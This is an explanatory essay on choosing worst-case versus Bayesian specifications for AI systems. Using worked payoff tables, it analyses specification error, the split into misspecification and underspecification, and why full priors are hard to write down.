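# Worst-case versus Bayesian specifications for AI systems: when the worst case is easier to specify than a prior

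## What a designer has to write down, and two ways of writing it

In artificial intelligence, a specification is the problem a designer writes down for a system to solve in place of the real one. The real problem is usually vague ("get the robot across the room"), so the written version must be exact enough that solving it takes only computation. The designer has to state what counts as a good outcome and account for what nobody knows in advance, such as how slippery the floor is, what other people will do, or which of several situations the system will meet.

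Designers have two standard ways of handling unknowns. In a Bayesian specification, the designer assigns a probability to every possibility, and the system should choose the behaviour with the highest probability-weighted average payoff. In a worst-case specification, the designer lists the possibilities without weighting them, and the system should choose the behaviour whose lowest payoff across the list is highest. Most AI researchers take the Bayesian form for granted. Designers use a worst-case specification when some feature of the problem is hard to describe correctly and they would rather have a system that copes with any value of it.

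### Specifying and solving

In the doctoral thesis *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, Dennis (2023) describes every application of AI as two steps. First the designer translates the real task into an explicit problem, such as finding the image classifier settings that make the fewest errors on a fixed set of handwritten digits. Then an algorithm solves that problem. This division lets people who write algorithms take the problem as given, without asking whether it was the right one.

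Dennis thinks the first step, specifying the problem, is becoming the bottleneck. Computation has become cheaper and algorithms have improved, so that computers learned to handle image recognition, Go and poker within about a decade. He expects that algorithms will soon solve most useful problems that someone manages to write down. Over the same period, designers have taken on jobs whose central terms (fairness, privacy, safety) are hard to define formally. Software that screens job applicants learns the biases in its data, and models that read medical images rely on accidental correlations, even though in such cases the algorithm has solved the problem it was given. Dennis does not measure how hard specification is, so the bottleneck claim is a judgement, but others share it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026),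 a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still treats defining a system's purpose as a research area of its own, separate from building the system and checking that it works.

A specification can fail in the part that describes what the designer wants. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), recounts an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The experimenters asked people to choose between short stretches of play, fitted a reward function to the choices, and trained a policy to maximise it. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but the trained policy climbed to the top and stayed there. According to Van Roy, people had chosen based on where a stretch of play was heading, but the fitted function rewarded a step towards the goal as though it were the goal itself.

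The player's goal in chess is easy to write down. Van Roy notes that, leaving draws aside, a designer can specify it exactly by assigning 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one, and 0 to every other. Any remaining difficulty in specifying chess must therefore come from the unknowns, especially how the opponent will play.

### Actions, worlds, utilities and policies

In Dennis's formulation, a decision problem consists of a set of actions, a set $\Theta$ of worlds, and a utility function $U$. Each world $\theta$ is one complete way the unknown features might turn out, and $U$ assigns a number $U(a,\theta)$ to taking action $a$ in world $\theta$.

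The utilities carry more information than a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1. If this person is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. Likewise, on a scale from 0 to 10, an outcome with utility 8 is as good as an 80% chance of the outcome rated 10 and a 20% chance of the outcome rated 0.

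Most systems act more than once, so the designer wants a rule and not a single act. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, possibly at random. For problems that unfold in steps, Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it as a map from everything observed so far (the states visited and the actions taken) to a probability distribution over the next action. Even the simplest kind, which ignores the past and always takes the same action in the same state, comes in great numbers: with 10 states and 4 actions there are $4^{10}$ of them, a little over a million. In a one-step problem a policy $\pi$ shrinks to a probability $\pi(a)$ for each action, and its utility in a world is the average

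$$U(\pi,\theta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,U(a,\theta).$$

### The two instructions

A prior $p$ is a probability distribution over worlds, held before any evidence arrives. The expected utility of a policy is its utility in each world, multiplied by the probability of that world and summed. A Bayesian specification consists of a prior and a utility function, with the instruction to find

$$\max_\pi \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta).$$

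Evidence that comes in later needs no further instruction, because a policy already covers every observation the agent might make.

For a worst-case specification the designer replaces the prior with an uncertainty set $W$, the set of possibilities over which to take the worst case. The instruction, known as maximin, is to find

$$\max_\pi \min_{w\in W} \sum_\theta w(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta).$$

Each $w$ in the set is a distribution over worlds, and a single world counts as a distribution that gives that world probability 1. Dennis credits the principle to the 1940s statistician Abraham Wald. For problems with many steps, *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the uncertainty set (or "ambiguity set") as a set of alternative models of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The formula gives the guaranteed value, which is the minimum expected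 utility that the worst-case policy achieves whichever member of the set is real.

The averaging over the agent's own random choices happens inside the minimum, so the worst case is the worst for the policy as a whole and does not depend on the outcome of any particular random choice. This is why randomising can raise a guarantee. The designer also has to write the uncertainty set, just as the designer of a Bayesian specification has to write the prior. If the set contains exactly one distribution, the two instructions are the same.

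### A table with three actions

Dennis uses a small game he calls "pay to guess the bit". The agent can either guess which of two worlds is real or take a safe payment instead. He leaves the payoffs as variables, $C$ for a correct guess and $I$ for the safe payment. Setting $C=10$ and $I=8$ gives the following table, where $p$ is the probability of world A.

| | World A | World B | Expected utility | Guaranteed |
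|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (guess A) | 10 | 0 | $10p$ | 0 |
| Action 2 (guess B) | 0 | 10 | $10(1-p)$ | 0 |
| Action 3 (safe) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Even mix of actions 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that maximises expected utility takes action 1 only if $10p$ exceeds 8, where $p$ is the probability it gives world A, so $p$ must be above 0.8. By symmetry, it takes action 2 if $p$ is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.8, it takes the safe payment. The threshold is 0.8 because the utility scale defines a payoff of 8 as worth an 80% chance of 10.

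Under maximin, with both worlds in the uncertainty set, the agent takes action 3, which guarantees 8. Either guess alone guarantees only 0. Tossing a fair coin between the guesses guarantees an expected payoff of 5, since the coin is right half the time in either world. No mixture of the three actions guarantees more than 8. If the agent takes them with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, its expected payoffs in the two worlds are $10q_1+8q_3$ and $10q_2+8q_3$. Their average is $5(q_1+q_2)+8q_3$, which is at most 8, and the lower payoff can't exceed the average. With general payoffs, the same argument makes the safe action the maximin choice whenever $I$ is more than half of $C$. Without the safe action, the maximin choice is the coin toss.

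The choice also depends on the width of the uncertainty set, which made the first answer cautious as much as the maximin rule did. Suppose the designer is sure that the probability of world A is between 0.85 and 0.95 and includes only those distributions. The worst case for action 1 is then a probability of 0.85, which gives it a guaranteed value of 8.5, so a maximin agent guesses A.

One of Grand-Clément's examples turns the bare guess into a problem with many steps. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state (reward 1) with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad state (reward 0). The other action swaps the two probabilities. After either action, the agent returns to the start. Let the uncertainty set contain every value of $p$ from 0 to 1, with $p$ the same on every visit. A policy that tosses a fair coin each time reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. A policy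 that uses past outcomes to estimate which action is better, and takes that action, would soon do much better if $p$ were 0.9. But its guaranteed value is no higher, because no policy does better than the coin when $p=1/2$. Maximin, taken literally, therefore ranks the two policies equally, and a designer who wants the one that learns has to specify that preference separately.

### The designer's belief, the agent's belief and the agent's rule

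People who argue about the two specifications often conflate what the designer believes, the belief the designer writes into the agent, and the rule the agent uses to choose. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

Dennis's case for worst-case specifications does not require a designer who cannot assign probabilities. In his formal model, the designer knows the true distribution that the agent will face. The algorithm that solves the problem has no access to this distribution and receives only what the designer can express in the available specifications. Textbooks, by contrast, usually introduce maximin as a rule for people who cannot assign probabilities at all. A survey chapter, also titled *Decision Theory*, calls that state "ignorance" and uses "ambiguity" for the state of someone who can assign probabilities to some possibilities but not others. The philosopher Wolfgang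 Schwarz doubts that any real decision-maker is ever ignorant in this sense, and he regards every rule for choosing under ignorance as terrible. His objection would be serious if Dennis's case relied on an ignorant designer.

The three-action table shows how such a designer might reason. Suppose the designer believes that worlds A and B are equally likely and can choose from only three specifications: a prior of 0.9 on A, a prior of 0.9 on B, and maximin over both worlds. With either prior, the agent guesses, which has an expected utility of 5 under the designer's own beliefs. With maximin, the agent takes the safe payment, worth 8. So a designer who maximises expected utility would build an agent that uses maximin instead.

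The example is contrived. Writing "0.5" is no harder than writing "0.9", and with only two worlds nobody needs maximin to avoid a bad prior. The example shows only that a Bayesian designer can coherently have Bayesian reasons for building a non-Bayesian agent. Whether real problems resemble the example depends on how hard it is to write down a good enough belief.

The agent's beliefs are a separate matter. A designer who thinks world A has a probability of 0.7 could give the agent a prior of 0.5 without any loss, because both priors lead to action 3. An onlooker who sees the agent take action 3 also cannot tell which rule it follows. It may be following maximin, or maximising expected utility with any prior between 0.2 and 0.8.

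Keeping these apart also provides a common measure of specifications. Dennis complains that arguments over worst-case planning tend to go nowhere, because one side warns that small errors in a model do harm, the other warns that excessive caution does, and they have no agreed statement that either could prove. He proposes solving a specification, applying the resulting policy to the real problem, and comparing its expected utility for the designer with the best that any policy could have earned there. He calls the shortfall specification error. He ignores how hard a specification is to solve, which is a simplification, since Grand-Clément obtains efficient algorithms for worst-case problems with many steps by adding assumptions about the shape of the uncertainty set.

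In the opening chapter of his thesis, Dennis argues that a designer may do better with a worst-case specification than with any simple Bayesian one when every belief simple enough to write down is wrong in important ways and the worst-case policy is nearly optimal for the real problem. He gives chess as an example of a problem that meets both conditions.

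## The argument and its two conditions

Dennis's argument is about a designer who must choose among imperfect specifications. In the second chapter of his thesis, he gives a model for comparing them, which he calls the specification design problem.

### Specification error

The model contains the actions, worlds and utility function already introduced, together with the true distribution $w_T$, a menu of specifications that the designer is able to write, and a solver that turns each specification $P$ on the menu into a policy $\pi^P$. As before, only the designer knows $w_T$. Let

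$$V(\pi)=\sum_\theta w_T(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta)$$

be the expected utility of a policy under the true distribution, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest $V$. In these terms, the specification error of $P$ is

$$SE(P)=V(\pi^*)-V(\pi^P).$$

The designer cannot change $V(\pi^*)$, so the specification with the lowest error is also the one that earns the most.

Dennis compares the designer's job to JPEG compression. An encoder discards most of the information in a photograph, and the result is good if a viewer doesn't notice the loss. A specification likewise discards most of the facts about the real problem, and it is good if the resulting policy does about as well as it would have with those facts.

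By this measure a specification can be false and still do no harm, as when a wrong probability leads the agent in the three-action table to the right action anyway. This partly answers a common worry, which draws on the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong and on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. If both were strictly true, every specification would be wrong and solving it would always end badly. Dennis therefore treats Goodhart's law as a tendency that careful design can resist. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that a formal objective can never fully capture what its developers want, even for an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. That may well be right, but it leaves open how much harm the mismatch does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out in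 its analysis of accidental catastrophes that a difference between the written objective and the intended one does not by itself show that the defect is consequential. Whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

### False claims and missing claims

A specification contains claims about features of the true distribution, such as "the car's average speed is 30 mph". For any specification $P$, Dennis imagines a corrected version that covers the same features and gives the true value of each. If $\pi^\perp$ is the policy that the solver produces from the corrected version, the error splits in two:

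$$SE(P)=\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-V(\pi^\perp)}_{\text{underspecification}}+\underbrace{V(\pi^\perp)-V(\pi^P)}_{\text{misspecification}}.$$

Underspecification error comes from what the designer left out, and misspecification error from what the designer got wrong. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses "misspecification" more broadly, for any gap between what a designer intended and what the designer implemented, which includes both kinds of error.

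Dennis illustrates the split with a car whose brakes have failed on a hill. The car is moving slowly but gathering speed, and there is a cliff at the bottom. The driver can stop only by steering into one of two walls, 200 or 800 metres ahead. The description omits the car's speed, its safety equipment and the damage from a crash, so nobody could specify any of the payoffs. The right decision is still obvious, so the underspecification error is zero. The driver should hit the near wall, because the car will be going faster at the far one and either wall is better than the cliff.

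A false claim about the speed would do no harm either, because the driver should take the near wall at any speed. Falsely claiming that the car will roll to a stop before it reaches the cliff would be a large misspecification error, because the driver could die as a result. Omitting the state of the brakes would also be harmful, because the best action depends on whether they work.

Misspecification error can be negative, but underspecification error can't, because no policy beats $\pi^*$. Suppose the designer of the three-action agent must round the probability of world A to 0, ½ or 1, and the solver treats the rounded figure as exact. If the true probability is 0.76, the correct claim is 1, so the agent guesses A and earns 7.6 on average. If the designer falsely claims ½, the agent takes the safe payment, worth 8. Correcting a mistake can therefore make a system worse if the specification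 still omits something that matters.

### When to stop specifying

A designer cannot write down everything, so Dennis asks which claims to write first and when to stop. He measures a claim by its specification value, the extra utility the designer gets when the solver has it. On a true-or-false test with one question worth 10 points and another worth 3, a guesser gets half the points on average, so supplying the answers is worth 5 and 1.5 points. The value of two claims together isn't always the sum of their separate values. If the test instead gives 10 points for getting at least one question right, a guesser averages 7.5. Supplying one answer is then worth 2.5 points, and supplying the other as well adds nothing.

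To find the best stopping point, he considers a task made up of many separate copies of "pay to guess the bit", with different payoffs. For each copy, the designer can either state the probability of world A or leave it out, in which case the solver assumes even odds. The designer makes errors, so random noise shifts every stated probability.

The two cases below use the payoffs from the earlier table (10 for a correct guess, 8 for the safe payment) and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the true probability of A is 0.95 and the designer leaves it out, the agent takes the safe payment and earns 8. If the designer states it with this noise, the agent earns about 9.1 on average, so stating it is worthwhile. If the true probability is 0.5, the agent already takes the best action without being told, so stating it can only hurt. About 23% of the time, the noise pushes the stated figure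 below 0.2 or above 0.8, and the agent guesses and earns 5 on average instead of 8, which makes the overall average loss about 0.7.

A good designer writes the valuable, low-risk claims first. Further claims add less value and more risk, and at some point the total error starts to rise. The best specification in Dennis's example is therefore incomplete. He compares this to the bias-variance trade-off in statistics, where a more flexible model fits the data better but also fits more of the noise. Dennis gives a worked example rather than a theorem, and he notes that neither part of the error has to rise or fall steadily as the specification grows. The example also doesn't yet give a reason to prefer the worst case, because the solver fills each gap with a prior of its own.

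### The premises

The argument for worst-case specifications has two premises.

1. Every belief simple enough to write is importantly wrong. For every prior $p$ on the menu, the policy $\pi^p$ that is best under $p$ has a specification error of at least some amount $\delta$.
2. The worst-case policy is nearly optimal for the real problem. Its specification error is at most some amount $\varepsilon$.

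If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\delta$, the worst-case specification has a lower error than any available prior. This inference is trivial, so the argument's strength depends entirely on its premises.

"Importantly" has to mean "expensively", because a belief can be false and harmless. It also takes a fairly large mistake to make a belief expensive. Let $g(\theta)=U(\pi^*,\theta)-U(\pi^p,\theta)$ be the advantage of the best policy over $\pi^p$ in each world. Since $\pi^p$ is best under $p$, the average of $g$ under $p$ is at most zero. Subtracting that average from the specification error can't make it smaller, so

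$$SE(p)=\sum_\theta w_T(\theta)\,g(\theta)\le\sum_\theta \big(w_T(\theta)-p(\theta)\big)\,g(\theta)\le R\sum_\theta\big|w_T(\theta)-p(\theta)\big|,$$

where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. In the three-action table $R$ is 10, so a prior that is off by 0.01 costs at most 0.2. Dennis writes that in the version without a safe action, a small change in belief can dramatically reduce performance. It can do so in one particular world, where the agent drops from 10 to 0. The average under the true distribution barely moves, because a small change flips the guess only when the two guesses are almost equally good. The premise about beliefs therefore requires every writable prior to be a long way from the truth, and in a direction that affects what the agent does.

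The two kinds of specification also fail in different ways. A prior assigns a probability to every world, so correcting it gives the true distribution, and all of its error is misspecification. A worst-case specification claims only that the true distribution lies in the uncertainty set. If that claim is true, it needs no correction, and all of the error is underspecification. A prior is precise but probably false, so a designer who replaces it with a worst-case specification gives up precision for a claim that is probably true.

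### All four combinations

The three-action table shows what happens when only one of the two premises holds. Here, an error of 1 or more counts as important, and anything less counts as nearly optimal. The uncertainty set contains both worlds, so the worst-case policy takes the safe payment.

| True probability of A | Priors the designer can write | Lowest error from a prior | Error from the worst case | Premises that hold |
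|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 on A, 0.9 on B | 3 | 0 | Both |
| 0.95 | 0.5 on each | 1.5 | 1.5 | Only "beliefs are importantly wrong" |
| 0.82 | 0.9 on A | 0 | 0.2 | Only "worst case is nearly optimal" |
| 0.95 | 0.9 on A | 0 | 1.5 | Neither |

The worst-case specification does better than the prior only in the top row. When the true probability of world A is 0.95 and the designer can write only even odds, the prior leads to a large error, but maximin has the same error because both choose the safe payment. With one more action available, maximin can do worse than a bad prior. Suppose a "cautious lean" pays 8.5 in world A and 7 in world B, and the designer can write only a prior of 0.8 on A. Under that prior the lean is worth 8.2, more than any other action. At the true probability it earns about 8.4 on average, for an error of about 1.1, while maximin still takes the safe payment and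 has an error of 1.5. A bad prior is therefore not enough reason to choose the worst-case specification, which may have a larger error.

When the true probability is 0.82, the worst-case policy does well, but a policy based on an easily written prior does slightly better. A designer with an adequate prior doesn't need a worst-case specification, even if the worst-case policy performs well.

### A bound on the worst-case policy's error

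The claim that the worst-case policy is nearly optimal would be of little use if the designer could check it only after deployment. A simple bound makes it checkable beforehand. Call the guaranteed value $G$. If the true distribution lies in the uncertainty set, the worst-case policy $\pi^W$ earns at least $G$ under it, so

$$SE(W)=V(\pi^*)-V(\pi^W)\le V(\pi^*)-G.$$

The error is at most the best achievable utility minus the guaranteed value $G$. In the three-action table, $G$ is 8. When A has probability 0.5, the best policy also earns 8, and the bound is 0. When A has probability 0.95, the best policy earns 9.5, and the bound is 1.5. The actual error equals the bound in both cases because the safe payment is the same in every world.

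The designer can use the bound without knowing the true distribution exactly. Solving the worst-case problem gives $G$, and any upper limit on the best achievable utility can be used for the other term. No policy in the table can get a utility above 10, so the worst-case policy's error is at most 2 whatever the true distribution is.

The same inequality holds for any other policy if its own minimum replaces $G$. For example, guessing A has a minimum of 0, so when the best achievable utility is 8, the bound on its error is 8. The worst-case policy has the highest minimum by definition and therefore the smallest bound. This makes it a reasonable choice when the designer knows little else, though a policy with a larger bound may still have a smaller error.

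The bound can be much too pessimistic. Suppose the uncertainty set also includes a third world, in which the safe payment is 2 and both guesses earn 0. The worst-case policy still takes the safe payment, but it guarantees only 2. If the third world never occurs and the other two are equally likely, the policy is optimal, yet the bound allows an error of 6. A large bound therefore doesn't show that the worst-case policy is far from optimal.

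Leaving a real possibility out of the set is more serious, because the guarantee then fails. In an earlier example, the designer was sure that the probability of A lay between 0.85 and 0.95, so the agent guessed A, with a guaranteed value of 8.5. If the probability is really 0.5, the agent earns 5. The bound on the error comes out at −0.5, though an error can't be negative, and the true error is 3.

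### Why a Bayesian designer can build a non-Bayesian agent

The top row of the table shows the earlier case, in which a designer who maximises expected utility picks maximin for the agent. This is consistent because expected utility governs the designer's choice from the menu, and the theory does not require the chosen instruction to have the same form as the designer's reasoning.

The preference for the worst case depends entirely on which specifications the designer cannot write. If the designer could write the true distribution as a prior, that specification would have zero error, and the worst case could at best tie with it.

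A similar problem arises in the economics of contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with employment contracts, which always leave something out, and notes that a designer may deliberately omit some of what they care about from an agent's reward function. If the learning algorithm will distort the objective, an objective that allows for the distortion can work better than one that accurately states what the designer wants. This example concerns rewards rather than beliefs, but in both cases the designer judges the instruction by its results.

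### If the designer knows the true distribution, why not write it down?

The formal model assumes that the designer knows $w_T$. The designer may still write something else because the model restricts the menu of specifications, and a designer can know $w_T$ without being able to express it in a form that a solver accepts. The assumption itself is harder to defend, since real designers do not know $w_T$.

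One defence is to replace the true distribution with the designer's uncertainty about it. Suppose the designer thinks the probability of A is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Guessing A then earns 3 or 7, for an average of 5, exactly as it would if the probability were known to be 0.5. In general, a designer who is unsure of the true distribution ranks specifications as though the average of the candidate distributions were true. The model still applies, though the designer may choose badly if that average is far from the truth.

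This risks a regress. Dennis declines to use the standard Bayesian measure of the value of information for choosing claims, because it would require a prior over what to specify, and someone would have to specify that prior too. Replacing $w_T$ with the designer's belief seems to bring the problem back, but comparing a few finished policies takes much less knowledge than writing a full belief. A designer who can try each policy on real cases needs only its average score. With payoffs between 0 and 10, about 400 independent trials are enough to estimate that average to within half a point, 19 times out of 20. The designer might learn very little from the same 400 cases about a distribution over millions of worlds.

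Rough knowledge of the probability can also be enough. If the designer is sure only that the probability of A lies between 0.3 and 0.7, either guess earns at most 7, while the safe payment earns 8. Using either prior in the top row of the table therefore loses at least 1, while using maximin loses nothing.

### Where the decision rule belongs

A more technical objection is that the second chapter of the thesis doesn't compare Bayesian and worst-case rules. Dennis treats the handling of unknowns as part of the solver, which he takes as given, and he leaves the effect of different decision rules to future work. He holds the solver fixed in all his results about the two kinds of error and the best length of a specification.

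The choice of solver matters. In a version of the three-action game where a correct guess of A pays 20, suppose the true probability of A is 0.1 but the designer makes no claim about it. A solver that assumes even odds guesses A, because it calculates an average payoff of 10, compared with 8 for the safe action. The guess actually earns 2 on average. A maximin solver takes the safe 8. The best action is to guess B, which earns 9 on average, so the same empty specification leads to an error of 7 with the even-odds solver and 1 with the maximin solver.

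This is easy to repair because the definition of the problem allows anything on the menu. Each specification can consist of a set of claims and an instruction for the solver to follow, either "maximise expected utility" or "maximise the minimum". The definition of specification error and the bound stay the same. This also fits wider usage, since *Alignment of Language Agents* counts the training algorithm, along with the environment and the reward function, among the things a designer specifies. The comparison is therefore legitimate, but it extends the second chapter and is not one of its results.

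### Whether the thesis proves that worst-case specifications are necessary

The abstract of Dennis's thesis announces an example in which a specification resembling worst-case maximisation is "practically unavoidable", because any Bayesian one would need excessive detail. The example is chess, and he argues for it in a paragraph of the introduction, with no formal model. The theorems in the third chapter concern self-referential claims, which are claims about how the agent's own policy will fare. One gives conditions under which an agent can consistently believe such a claim, and another gives conditions under which two interpretations of the claim lead to compatible behaviour. Neither sets a minimum length for a prior that would produce the same policy as the worst-case specification.

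The chapter's case for necessity rests on the example of a broken-down car. The engine has one of six faults, and the agent has time for one repair. A working engine is worth 25 and a mechanic costs 5, so paying the mechanic is worth 20. A repair by the agent earns 25 if it addresses the right fault and 0 otherwise, so it is worth trying only if the agent is at least 80% sure of the fault. The agent is 90% sure that there is water in the fuel, but the actual fault is the ignition timing, so the repair will fail.

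Correcting this agent fact by fact is slow. After learning that there is no water in the fuel, it becomes 90% sure that the air intake is blocked. After learning that the intake is clear, it becomes 90% sure that there is a hole in the cylinder. The agent needs four such corrections before it gives up and pays the mechanic. Telling it that it has at most an even chance of fixing the engine is enough on its own, because attempting the repair is then worth at most 12.5.

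But the designer could also replace the bad prior with a one-sentence Bayesian specification that all six faults are equally likely. Each repair would then be worth 25/6, or about 4.2, and the agent would pay the mechanic. Maximin over the six faults also leads to the mechanic, so the example doesn't distinguish the two approaches. It shows that one well-chosen claim can quickly fix a particular overconfident belief, but not that an adequate belief is hard to write.

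Dennis says that the six faults simplify a much more complicated machine, and he could reply that listing the possible faults is the hard part. The worst-case designer has to do some of that work too, since the uncertainty set must include whatever is actually wrong with the engine. A longer list of equally likely faults would also make the agent even less inclined to attempt a repair.

A proof of necessity would need a measure of specification length, and would have to show that for some natural problem, every prior below a certain length performs worse than a short worst-case specification. The number of claims, a measure from the second chapter, might work, but the third chapter doesn't apply it to priors.

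## Why a full belief is hard to write down

The first premise is that every prior available to the designer is wrong in a way that matters, so one good prior would refute it. To defend the premise, a designer has to show that an accurate prior is unavailable and that using an inaccurate one would lead to significantly worse results.

### The size of a full belief

Suppose the unknown part of a problem consists of $n$ yes-or-no features, such as whether each door in a building is locked. The answers can combine in $2^n$ ways. A belief gives each combination a probability, and because the probabilities sum to 1, the last one follows from the others. A full belief therefore takes $2^n-1$ numbers, which is 1,023 for ten features and 1,048,575 for twenty. A designer writing one number a second without a break would need 12 days for twenty features and 34 years for thirty.

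Nobody writes beliefs this way. Designers use shortcuts, and each shortcut assumes something that the specification never states.

One shortcut is to treat the features as independent, which takes only $n$ numbers. Suppose a designer correctly estimates that each of three backup pumps fails in 1% of storms. If the failures are independent, all three pumps fail together in one storm in a million. If the pumps share a power line and fail only when it does, the designer's three numbers are still correct, but all three pumps fail together in one storm in a hundred.

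A uniform prior makes strong assumptions, even though it requires no numbers and looks like a neutral admission of ignorance. For twenty doors, a uniform prior over every combination of locked and unlocked doors gives a 98.8% chance that between 5 and 15 are locked. It also prevents the agent from learning about one door from another, so after nineteen doors turn out to be locked, the twentieth still has even odds. A uniform prior also depends on how the designer describes the unknown. Suppose a car covers 60 miles at a constant speed between 30 and 60 mph. A uniform prior over speed gives an even chance that it goes faster than 45 mph, while a uniform prior over journey time gives a one-in-three chance.

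The designer can also choose a standard curve with a few adjustable parameters. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider a normal distribution fitted to data from a different distribution. With enough data, the fitted curve has the right mean and standard deviation, but the true chance of landing six or more standard deviations from the mean can be 14 million times what the curve implies. They acknowledge that this comparison is extreme, since a moderate amount of such data would obviously not look normal. They worry more about data that look normal in the middle but have fat tails, because a sample of reasonable size may not reveal the mistake and the rare disasters come from the tails.

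One less drastic shortcut is to assume that each of the twenty features depends directly on at most three others. Then 160 numbers are enough, once the designer has said which features affect which. The figure of $2^n-1$ applies to an arbitrary belief, so it doesn't show that every belief with a shorter description is bad.

A short program can define a distribution over even an enormous world. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use 12 symbols of Python to define a uniform distribution over the states of a Minecraft world with a billion cells and 440 possible contents for each. They argue informally that no program this short could favour worlds containing the buildings and parks a player wants, because it would have to describe those buildings and parks. They use this point to define a catastrophe, but it also applies to priors, since a short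 prior can cover a huge world but can include very few facts specific to it.

### When a wrong belief is expensive

The usual measure of how far apart two beliefs are is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$d(p,q)=\max_A|p(A)-q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_\theta|p(\theta)-q(\theta)|.$$

It runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs that share no possibilities. With only two worlds, it is the difference between the two beliefs' probabilities for world A.

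If all utilities lie between 0 and $B$, the earlier bound on the error of a prior becomes

$$SE(p)\le 2B\,d(w_T,p).$$

Dennis argues that small errors of belief can be harmful, using a problem he calls "guess the bit", which is the three-action table without its safe payment. If the true probability of world A is 0.51 and the designer writes 0.49, the agent guesses B and earns 4.9 on average instead of 5.1, a loss of 0.2. The distance between the two beliefs is 0.02, so the bound allows a loss of 0.4. If the designer had written a figure just under 0.5, the loss would still be 0.2 and the bound would be only slightly higher, so no general bound of this form can be tighter.

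He plots each policy as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in worlds A and B. The policies that no other policy beats in both worlds form the Pareto frontier. In "guess the bit", the frontier is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). A belief corresponds to a set of parallel lines, each joining points of equal expected utility. The best policy is on the outermost line that touches the frontier. Near even odds, these lines are almost parallel to the frontier, so a slight change in the belief can tilt them enough to move the best policy from one end to the other.

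Specification error depends on the gap between two lines of equal expected utility, one through each policy, with the slope set by the true distribution. When the true odds are nearly even, these lines nearly coincide even though the two policies are far apart, so switching policies lowers expected utility only slightly.

Restoring the safe payment adds a corner to the frontier at (8, 8), which is the best point whenever the agent's probability of A is between 0.2 and 0.8. In Dennis's version of the game, the agent has to be 90% confident before it guesses. With the 0.8 threshold, suppose the true probability of A is 0.5. Writing down 0.79 does no harm, but writing down 0.9 makes the agent guess A and lowers its expected payoff by 3. The safe payment makes the policy much less sensitive to errors in the written probability, but an error large enough to make the agent guess loses far more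 than the slip from 0.51 to 0.49.

The bound also gives the minimum error needed for the first condition to hold. To lose an amount $\delta$, the designer must write a prior at a distance of at least $\delta/2B$ from the truth. For a loss of a tenth of the full range, that distance is 0.05, which means misjudging the probability of some event by at least five percentage points. Even an error that large may not be enough, since the prior of 0.79 was off by 0.29 and did no harm. Dennis writes only that simple beliefs "could be importantly wrong", which is weaker than the premise.

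Five percentage points is not much when there are many unknowns. Suppose the features are independent, each has a true probability of 0.5, and the designer writes 0.6 for each. The distance between the two beliefs is 0.1 for one feature, about 0.34 for twenty and about 0.69 for a hundred. Because small errors add up, the first condition is easier to meet in a complicated problem, but only if the payoffs depend on many of the features together. Errors about irrelevant features don't matter. As Dennis remarks, a designer who wants a robot to walk across a room doesn't need to know the positions and colours of all the bicycles in France.

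### Acting repeatedly on a wrong belief

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) tests whether an agent can overcome a poor prior by learning. It studies Thompson sampling, a popular method for problems in which the agent must try options to find out how good they are. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current belief, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates its belief based on the result.

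They proved that over $H$ steps a prior at distance $\varepsilon$ from the right one changes the total expected reward by at most about $H^2\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the worst case the loss is of this order. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total can't exceed $H$, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches about $1/H$, which is only 0.001 for a thousand steps.

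Some of this sensitivity comes from Thompson sampling, which does not maximise expected utility under its own prior. The earlier bound, with $B$ equal to $H$, applies to a policy that does, so such a policy would lose at most $2H\varepsilon$. With a thousand steps and a distance of 0.001, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 1,000. An exactly Bayesian policy can therefore tolerate a slightly wrong prior much better than Thompson sampling is guaranteed to, though it is usually far harder to compute.

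A badly wrong prior can do lasting damage, because the agent may never collect the evidence that would correct it. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with a few safe options, which succeed half the time, and a few risky ones. There is a substantial chance that one of the risky options succeeds three-quarters of the time, but the prior gives each of them only a $1/T^2$ chance of being that good, where $T$ is the number of steps. An agent using Thompson sampling then has only about a $1/T$ chance of ever trying a risky option. If the true chance that a good one exists is a half, the agent misses about one success every eight steps on average, and this rate does not shrink however long it runs.

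In both of these results, the agent's hypotheses include the true one, and only the weights on them are wrong. Much less is known about agents whose hypotheses are all false. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) calls Thompson sampling's behaviour in that situation "poorly understood" and gives a complete analysis for two options.

### Inference when every hypothesis is false

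A prior here covers everything unknown, including how observations arise, so a wrong assumption about measurement noise is also a wrong prior. Statisticians have long hoped that such errors are mild, and that with enough data Bayes' rule will converge on the hypothesis closest to the truth.

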